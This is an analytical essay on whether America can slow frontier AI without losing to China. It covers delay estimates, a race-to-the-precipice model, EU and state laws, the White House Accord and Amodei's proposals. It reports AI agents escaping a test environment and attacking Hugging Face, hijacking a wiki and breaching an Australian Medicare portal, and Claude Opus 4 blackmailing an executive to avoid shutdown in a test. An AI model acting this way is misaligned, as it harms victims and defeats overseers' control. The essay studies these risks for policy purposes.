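Scott Alexander thinks most proposed safety rules would use up hardly any of the American lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, he considers bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require the biggest developers to publish safety policies, test for dangerous abilities and not punish whistleblowers. He estimates that two non-profits that run such tests have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, so he allows $25 million for a large lab. That is at most a thousandth of what he expected training GPT-6 to cost. AI lab employees told him that delays and complexity would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs, and he adds perhaps another 1% for likely future demands, such as outside audits.

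Alexander puts America's compute at ten times China's and treats that advantage as a lead of one to two years. Under these rules, America's largest model could be about 9.8 times the size of China's largest, rather than ten times. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the rules would shorten it by three to six days.

Even if Alexander is wrong by a factor of ten, the country loses only a month or two. However, the tenfold compute advantage he cites has not produced a measured lead of one to two years. He says that advances in one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen, which would explain why. More importantly, his estimate covers rules meant to make companies test and disclose, not to slow them down. It does not show that a country could slow down substantially without losing too much ground, and Alexander accepts that the Chinese threat would be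 a relevant objection to rules that would substantially slow American AI.

### What deliberate slowdowns would gain

In November 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

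The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research. In the modelled scenario, the pretraining run starts six weeks late but research and development continue. Researchers can use those weeks to improve their algorithms and experiment with existing models, so the delayed run probably starts from a better design and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

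Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that slows down for six weeks may lose a good part of its lead over a domestic competitor while hardly changing the date when someone builds dangerous AI.

Other measures would gain more time. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on artificial superintelligence (ASI). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable.

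| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research (Lifland) |
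| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

A waiting period delays progress relatively little because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. It still causes more delay than a single late training run, because it applies to every new model. These estimates are not independent, since they all come from the AI Futures Project or use its model. Lifland also stresses that the figures for waiting periods are the middle of a wide range.

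Amodei has argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Of the measures in the table, only the compute cap comes close to gaining that much time, and the AI Futures Project thinks the American lead would last about a year. Larsen and Dean expect a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable. Lifland says very low risk requires many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with other countries. He would pause American research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

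### Why a lead may not go into safety

A developer with a lead may not use it to be more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, wins. The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

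Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Teams do not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety while the others keep theirs. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *e* times the safety level to that team. On the other hand, it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

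safety = *μ* / (*en*)

or when safety is complete, if this comes to more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and how careful it can be depends on its lead over the second. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its safety level below the top team's by more than the gap in capability. If the top team is careful enough, the second prefers to let it win. The top team can therefore set its safety level as high as its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, and still win. If the top two are level, the winner takes no precautions, which is close to Amodei's point about evenly matched rivals.

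The table gives the probability of disaster when *μ* is 2 and *e* is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners because it has little chance otherwise, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does so to stay in front. A team without this information has more reason to be careful, since it might win anyway. Less hostility lowers the risk considerably. With two teams and public information, halving *e* reduces it from 42% to 23%.

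There are exceptions. If skill matters enough and teams know only their own capability, adding teams makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. When skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The model leaves out much of the real race. It assumes that there is one finish and one winner, that all teams are equally hostile to each other, and that nobody can copy a rival's work. It is still useful here because it treats safety as something competitors choose in response to one another. It also suggests that public rankings showing the gap between labs could encourage recklessness, although governments would need much the same information to trust each other in a deal. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

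The gap between the top two teams also tends to be smaller when there are more teams. This is a serious problem for the plan to use America's lead to slow down, because several American labs are only a few months apart. A lab that slowed down alone could lose its place to an American competitor well before a Chinese one caught up. The country could use its lead over China only if its labs slowed down together, by agreement or because the government made them.

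## Whether a government can govern deployment within its borders

Most governments would be new to making AI labs slow down, but they routinely decide what companies may sell. They license medicines and ground unsafe aircraft without asking other countries' permission. Whether the same powers work for AI depends on where a finished model goes. A lab usually uses the model in-house first and then sells access to it, but it may also publish the weights or have them stolen. At any stage, an agent (a model that carries out computer tasks by itself) may act on machines in another country.

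| Step | What the developer's government can do | What other governments can do |
|---|---|---|
| The lab uses the model internally | Inspect it, set conditions or forbid it | Very little directly |
| The lab sells access at home | License, suspend or ban the service | Very little directly |
| Customers abroad use the service | Restrict exports | Set conditions for their own market, fine the company or block the service |
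| The lab publishes the weights | Forbid publication beforehand | Forbid companies on their territory to host or use the model |
| Someone steals the weights | Require good security beforehand and prosecute any thief it can catch | Prosecute thieves on their own territory |
| An agent acts on computers abroad | Investigate and punish the developer | Repair the damage, and punish the developer if it does business there |

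The table applies only to governments that have passed suitable laws, and many haven't. Even with such laws, a government has the most control while the weights are on servers owned by a company it can punish.

### Selling access to a model

When a lab sells access to a model through a service, customers send requests and the weights stay where they are. The lab can change the model, refuse some customers or withdraw it from everyone within a day, and its government can order it to. Another government has some of the same power if the lab wants customers in its country. For example, Australia has enforced a ban on children under 16 holding accounts on popular social media platforms since December 2025, as ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) mentions. Foreign companies run most of those platforms.

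The European Union has gone furthest in applying this power to AI. Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the output is for use in the EU, so a company cannot avoid the law just by keeping its servers in California.

Under the EU's AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It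 can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks and impose fines (the law firm Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, Quartz (2026) reports.

The EU has postponed part of the AI Act, but not the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for superintelligence. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes how legislators rushed through an amendment in July 2026 to delay the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Systems on the Act's main list now have until 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, and AI built into certain regulated products has until August 2028.

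For those models, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. (Practices that the Act bans outright carry a maximum of €35 million or 7%, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025).) Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a large American lab could owe far more than 3% of what it earns in Europe. That is enough to make a company take paperwork and testing seriously, but a lab that expected superintelligence to bring it a large share of the world economy could decide the fine was worth paying. Losing the European market would hurt more, but only if the lab sells there.

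Europe also has to be willing to use these powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That focus would suit regulators concerned about superintelligence, since only a few companies are close to building it. But nearly all of those companies are American. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face consequences. A government with clear legal authority over a foreign lab may still hesitate to use it, because the lab's own government can retaliate.

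The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a state built superintelligence as a military project, the Act would not apply to it, even inside the EU.

### Published and stolen weights

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. A court can order the lab and websites to delete their copies, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep running the model in any country and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The lab's government therefore has to act before publication. Governments of other countries can test the model and keep local companies from using it, but this doesn't stop someone abroad from using it against those countries.

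In June 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave Congress a comparison of how AI models responded to 24 expert-level questions about making biological weapons (Clark, 2025, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*). R1-0528, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, refused to answer four of them. Two of Anthropic's Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12. Anthropic was testing a competitor, and its own models still answered about half of the questions, so the test does not show that they were safe. But the US government could have required Anthropic to do better, while it had no such authority over DeepSeek, which had already published the model's weights.

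European law is also less effective for openly released models. The AI Act exempts most AI *systems* released under free and open-source licences, although the exemption doesn't mention the underlying *models*. A European fine would do little to deter a foreign lab that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe.

For ordinary misuse, this gap in national control may be tolerable. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months, so defenders with access to the stronger models have some time to find and fix weaknesses before everyone can exploit them. The delay is much less reassuring for superintelligence, because if defenders could not contain the first such system, getting the second one a few months later would not help them.

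Theft gets around every rule that relies on the developer's cooperation. Clark asked Congress for export restrictions on some model weights, which would stop an American company from sending them to a Chinese customer but would not stop a Chinese spy from stealing them. The American government can require labs to protect their weights, and it can prosecute a thief within its reach. It probably cannot get the weights back from a foreign government, and it may not know about the theft, because the lab still has its own copy. A state that had stolen a model would also have good reason to keep it secret and not sell it, so regulators elsewhere would have no product to block. The thief would still need chips to run the model, which gives other countries another way to limit the damage.

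### Agents that act in other countries

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that had broken out of a closed test environment spent six days attacking Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) describes a review by the research institute METR, which found that about 700 agents took part directly and roughly 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

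OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so in this case the United States had authority over the developer and could protect the victim. It still did not prevent the attack. A rule on releasing models would not have applied, because OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it had never released. An effective American rule on how labs contain and monitor their test systems might have prevented the attack without an international treaty.

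Another group of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). The company later filed an incident report with the EU. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out two weaknesses in the European reporting rules. If a model does something unintended that causes no measurable harm, the case "has no obvious reporting clock". The duty to report serious incidents also starts only when the provider places the model on the market, so it may not cover agents running on unreleased models.

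The Australian case did cross a border. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and took public and non-public data from it. (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance.) Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

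| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that a government agency keeps for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal is vulnerable |
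| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute have now been told |

OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia of the breach, including at least 29 days after discovering it. A law requiring companies to report incidents promptly after discovery could have eliminated most of those 29 days. To shorten the period before discovery, which lasted up to 54 days, the law would also have had to require labs to monitor their agents as they worked. The Australian government was itself responsible for the nine days the news took to reach its highest level.

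The harm was small. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. But Australia had no chance to approve or refuse the agent, which was not for sale anywhere. Afterwards, it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

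### What Australia can do about it

The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, prepared for the prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents with fixed deadlines. The government accepted all the recommendations and plans a regulator that could fine companies for failing to report quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. It will also consider a criminal offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

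The planned standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, and would require security controls at all stages of a model's development. Australia would be using access to its market to influence what happens inside laboratories in the United States, which is a much bolder use of territorial law than checking products on sale. PM&C evidently sees that Australia's leverage is limited, because the review also recommends increasing that leverage by encouraging leading labs to do research and training in the country.

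This may well work on OpenAI, which apologised and has a business to protect. It would have less effect on a lab with no interest in Australian customers. A company that found the rules too burdensome could also withdraw its service from Australia. Unlike a car taken off Australian roads, the same model could keep running elsewhere, and its agents could still reach Australian computers over the internet.

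Neither incident shows that a superintelligence would escape or that governments could not stop one, because these agents were far from superintelligent and people discovered what they had done. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the data was not behind "a particularly high fence". Amodei makes the more worrying argument that agents with similar motives and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. In September he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The two break-ins support only part of that forecast, by showing that a leading lab can fail to notice for weeks what its own agents are doing.

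### Managing the danger at home but not in China

In an experiment by Anthropic, its Claude Opus 4 model played an assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and would soon shut it down. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark also testified that models from every major lab had behaved similarly in tests, and said of the risk, "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China."

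The second half is legally correct, since Congress cannot order a Chinese lab to test a model, let an inspector in or stop using a system internally. Clark added that DeepSeek, unlike the leading American labs, had published no policy committing it to test for dangerous capabilities. But others may be able to manage the risk in China, including the Chinese government, which has legal power over its labs and does not want to lose control of their systems. Clark's main remedy, tighter export controls on chips, is also an attempt to limit from outside what Chinese labs can build.

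The first half was a claim about what Americans could do, and the events of 2026 suggest that they were not doing it reliably. OpenAI failed to contain its agents in the United States, where Clark thought the risk was manageable, and Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. At the time of the testimony, Anthropic tested its models with the government under a voluntary agreement and kept, in Clark's words, "full autonomy" over whether to release them. The American government could have demanded more. Its authority over its own labs is an advantage of local control, but that authority protects people only if the government uses it.

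### Why rules on release can come too late

Amodei's comparison with aviation works for products that do most of their harm through wide use. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, a few hundred testers may find the problem before it reaches millions of patients, and the regulator can then delay the release.

Unlike an aircraft inspected in a hangar, an AI agent is already acting while its developer tests it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. If a superintelligence might act against its developer's wishes, that risk begins the first time the developer runs it.

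European lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers a model before its release. *Article 2* excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that internal tests of an unreleased model, like the one in July, fall outside the Act. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) gives arguments on both sides. One argument for covering internal use is that "putting into service" includes a company's supply of a system for its own use in the EU. Another is that a system's output may be used in the EU even if the system is not. The exclusion also does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and a regulator might argue that giving an agent access to live websites counts as such testing. These arguments are reasonable, but a lab outside Europe that had not released its model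 would have a strong case against them.

The gap matters more as AI takes over AI research. A lab may get more value from using its best model to build the next one than from selling it, and may keep it in-house for months. A government that regulated only release would have no occasion to examine that model, even if the lab were within its borders.

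## Rules for AI labs: company commitments and national law

To reach a model before its release, a government has to regulate the lab that builds it. Having so few labs at the frontier makes this more practical. The top four companies on Martin's list are all American, so Congress could bind the companies most likely to build superintelligence first. The US government has already given a lab orders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

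Rules on labs can also cover stages of development that rules on products miss. An inspector can check whether a lab monitors the agents in its test environments, how well it protects its models' weights and whether it uses a new model to help design the next one.

Congress had done little to restrain the AI industry by September, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Most existing rules are company promises or state laws, and the stronger measures are still proposals.

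| Measure | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs' safety frameworks | The lab that wrote the framework | A model reaches a level of capability that the lab has chosen | Mostly the lab | Bad publicity, or a fine where state law applies |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP, mainly those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developing or releasing such a model, or a serious incident | State officials, using the companies' reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
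| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same events, from January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | Training or deploying a frontier model | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's proposals | Frontier developers | Training, release, or use in AI research | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | The government could block or reverse a release |
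| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (a bill) | Any person or organisation | Developing or deploying superintelligence | A new federal department | Up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty" |

### Safety frameworks and state laws

A safety framework is a lab's public promise about what it will do if its models become dangerous. The lab names a capability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and tests new models for it. It promises to add stronger safeguards before going further if a model has the capability. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. The lab chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy.

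California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives these promises some legal force. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if they don't. A company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The fine is also a weak deterrent, since the maximum for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

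Unlike many product laws, SB 53 covers internal use. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company escapes oversight, and the company must regularly send California a summary of its assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A break-in like the Australian one would probably have to qualify on other grounds, such as that the model had deceived its developer and shown a greatly increased risk of catastrophe.

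The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 went further than California's law and would have forbidden companies to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's, which dropped that prohibition but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Both laws help the public and regulators learn what labs are doing, but neither lets a regulator stop a lab from training a model because it is too dangerous.

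Anthropic supported both laws and a similar one in Illinois. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He expected transparency to produce the evidence for better rules later. By June 2026 he thought this evidence had arrived and it was time for binding regulation.

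### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of safeguards that each company should set up:

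1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which oversees the others and receives their reports.

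The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

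The accord covers training, so it is broader than a rule on releases. An auditor might notice that a lab was failing to monitor its agents long before a victim did. But an auditor who finds a serious problem can only report it, and the company then decides whether to stop. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". But the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

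### Amodei's proposals for federal law

Amodei's June proposal would require outside tests of models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and would let the government block their release. Either a government agency or private companies licensed and inspected by the government could run the tests. Labs would also have to protect their weights, hire people to attack their defences and report safety incidents promptly. The law would need safeguards to stop officials from favouring some companies over others.

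In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

- *Risk assessment:* developers must assess the dangers of their models.
- *Testing and auditing:* outsiders must check the models and the company's safety practices.
- *Embedded evaluators:* every leading lab must admit them, as Anthropic has agreed to do.
- *A speed limit:* labs must observe the 60- to 90-day wait before using a much stronger model in AI research, to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
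- *Pacing:* the law must give society a way to slow progress at the frontier.

The first two resemble the June proposal, but the others would give outsiders a say over what happens inside a lab and how fast it moves. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed every safety rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and adds that liability is vital but not enough on its own. One reason is that a court can take no more than a company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage a company from taking a small risk of killing millions of people.

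Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Such rules can help a large company, because small competitors find audits and paperwork harder to afford. But the proposed wait for models that advance the frontier would slow the leading company most, and it is several times longer than the one Anthropic has adopted for itself. The accusation is more convincing for testing, which Anthropic already does, than for the wait.

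### Banning superintelligence in one country

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a system for reviewing models. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as evading shutdown, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

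Several employees of leading labs have endorsed the bill. One of them, the OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games." But Cappelletti said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

The bill's two definitions of superintelligence also pose problems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. One definition includes any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower standard than surpassing the best humans at nearly everything, and today's best models arguably meet it. The other covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.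 This is closer to what the sponsors fear, but a regulator would need a safe way to test whether a model has that ability.

Although the prohibition applies to every "person or entity", American courts have little power over a researcher in Beijing. To stop foreign developers, the sponsors rely on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. The bill would make these official US policy, but it could not make other governments agree.

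ControlAI supports a national ban on superintelligence even if other countries don't adopt one, but not a unilateral ban on the chips and models that lead to it. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable and could stage a coup against its own country's government, so a country that gives it up loses nothing it could safely have used. Chips and existing AI systems, which they call "precursors", are useful to armies, scientists and businesses. A country that gave these up alone would become weaker in the hope that its rivals would follow. Leahy and Alfour would restrict precursors through agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined.

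For this reason they oppose a ban on new American data centres, like the one Senator Sanders proposed in March in the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). They also doubt that such a ban would work, because labs could use existing data centres, improve their algorithms or build abroad.

The distinction between superintelligence and its precursors is sensible, but hard to turn into law. Nobody knows exactly which training run would produce superintelligence, so a cautious government would have to stop its labs some way short of it. It would then give up the most valuable precursors and, if it acted alone, suffer much of the loss that Leahy and Alfour want to avoid. A lab could also move abroad to escape a ban on superintelligence, as it could to escape a ban on data centres, unless the government stopped it from taking its weights and chips.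 Leahy and Alfour's argument is strongest for a ban with a small safety margin, but a smaller margin makes the ban riskier.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done alone

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and used the pause to deal with the failure. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

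Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei promised in September. It also delayed pretraining its next model, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment, and Lotz reports that it would wait longer if necessary. No particular incident prompted these measures. Amodei calls the company's 14-day wait an experiment and a small first step towards a legal speed limit.

These measures show that a lab can slow down voluntarily, but they are brief, and it's hard to judge how much they cost. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not regard a brief delay as a disaster. They might react differently to a delay of a year.

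### Whether such promises last

The history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy suggests that promises to slow down are fragile when competitors don't share them. The original policy committed the company to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a third version that dropped the unconditional promise to pause and separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

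Advocates of a worldwide ban use the same reasoning, but here a lab used it to explain why it might not stop. Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. In the new version, it also committed to publishing regular risk reports and a set of safety goals, which is much less demanding than stopping.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 similarly allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Such clauses may be reasonable, since a lab that falls far behind loses its influence. But if every lab has one, a single careless competitor, possibly in China, can release all the others from their promises.

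Nine months after dropping the unconditional promise, Anthropic delayed a training run, though no rule required it to. By then it was probably the leading company, so the delay fits the narrower promise well. A lab may be willing to give up part of a lead, but someone else must enforce a rule that also has to hold when the lab is behind.

The pressure to drop such a promise is largely commercial. Amodei warned in September that commercial incentives could lead to a "race to the bottom". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes this concern is genuine but secondary to Amodei's business ambitions. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The company's shares began trading in November. Amodei responds to such criticism by saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of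 its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

### Whether labs can police themselves

Karpf objects mainly to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks have those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without such backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal.

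He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn as much, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, many will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf cites another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that the research institute METR is too small to check on Anthropic and that the company can revoke any authority METR has.

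This is a strong objection to relying on voluntary evaluators, and Amodei largely accepts its conclusion, since the November proposals would make them compulsory. A law could also deal with pay, for example by charging labs a fee, letting a regulator choose and pay the evaluators, and forbidding the evaluators to join the lab for some years afterwards. There would still be a shortage of people who understand frontier models and don't already work for a lab or hope to.

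Having outside evaluators inside an AI lab is better than having none, even if the lab admits them voluntarily. They can notice a dangerous practice that the public would otherwise never hear about, and if the lab suddenly expelled them, that would warn everyone. This works only if the evaluators are free to publish what they find.

### The antitrust problem

Labs that hesitate to slow down alone could agree to do it together, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders made what amounted to an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman had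 said that safety work need not wait for one.

The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and publicly saying that everyone should slow down is different from secretly agreeing to do so. The lawsuit could still discourage labs from discussing the details that a coordinated slowdown would need, such as how long each would wait and how the others could check. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question, most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

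A lab that slows down alone avoids the antitrust risk because it has made no agreement with its competitors. A law that slowed every lab would avoid it too, because companies that obey the same law are not colluding. The risk therefore favors legislation over a private agreement, but it is not an argument against a slowdown itself.

### Does good practice spread?

Amodei thinks careful labs can change the behaviour of others without an agreement, through what he calls a "race to the top". Competitors can adopt safety methods that a lab publishes, and they may have to match its practices to attract staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

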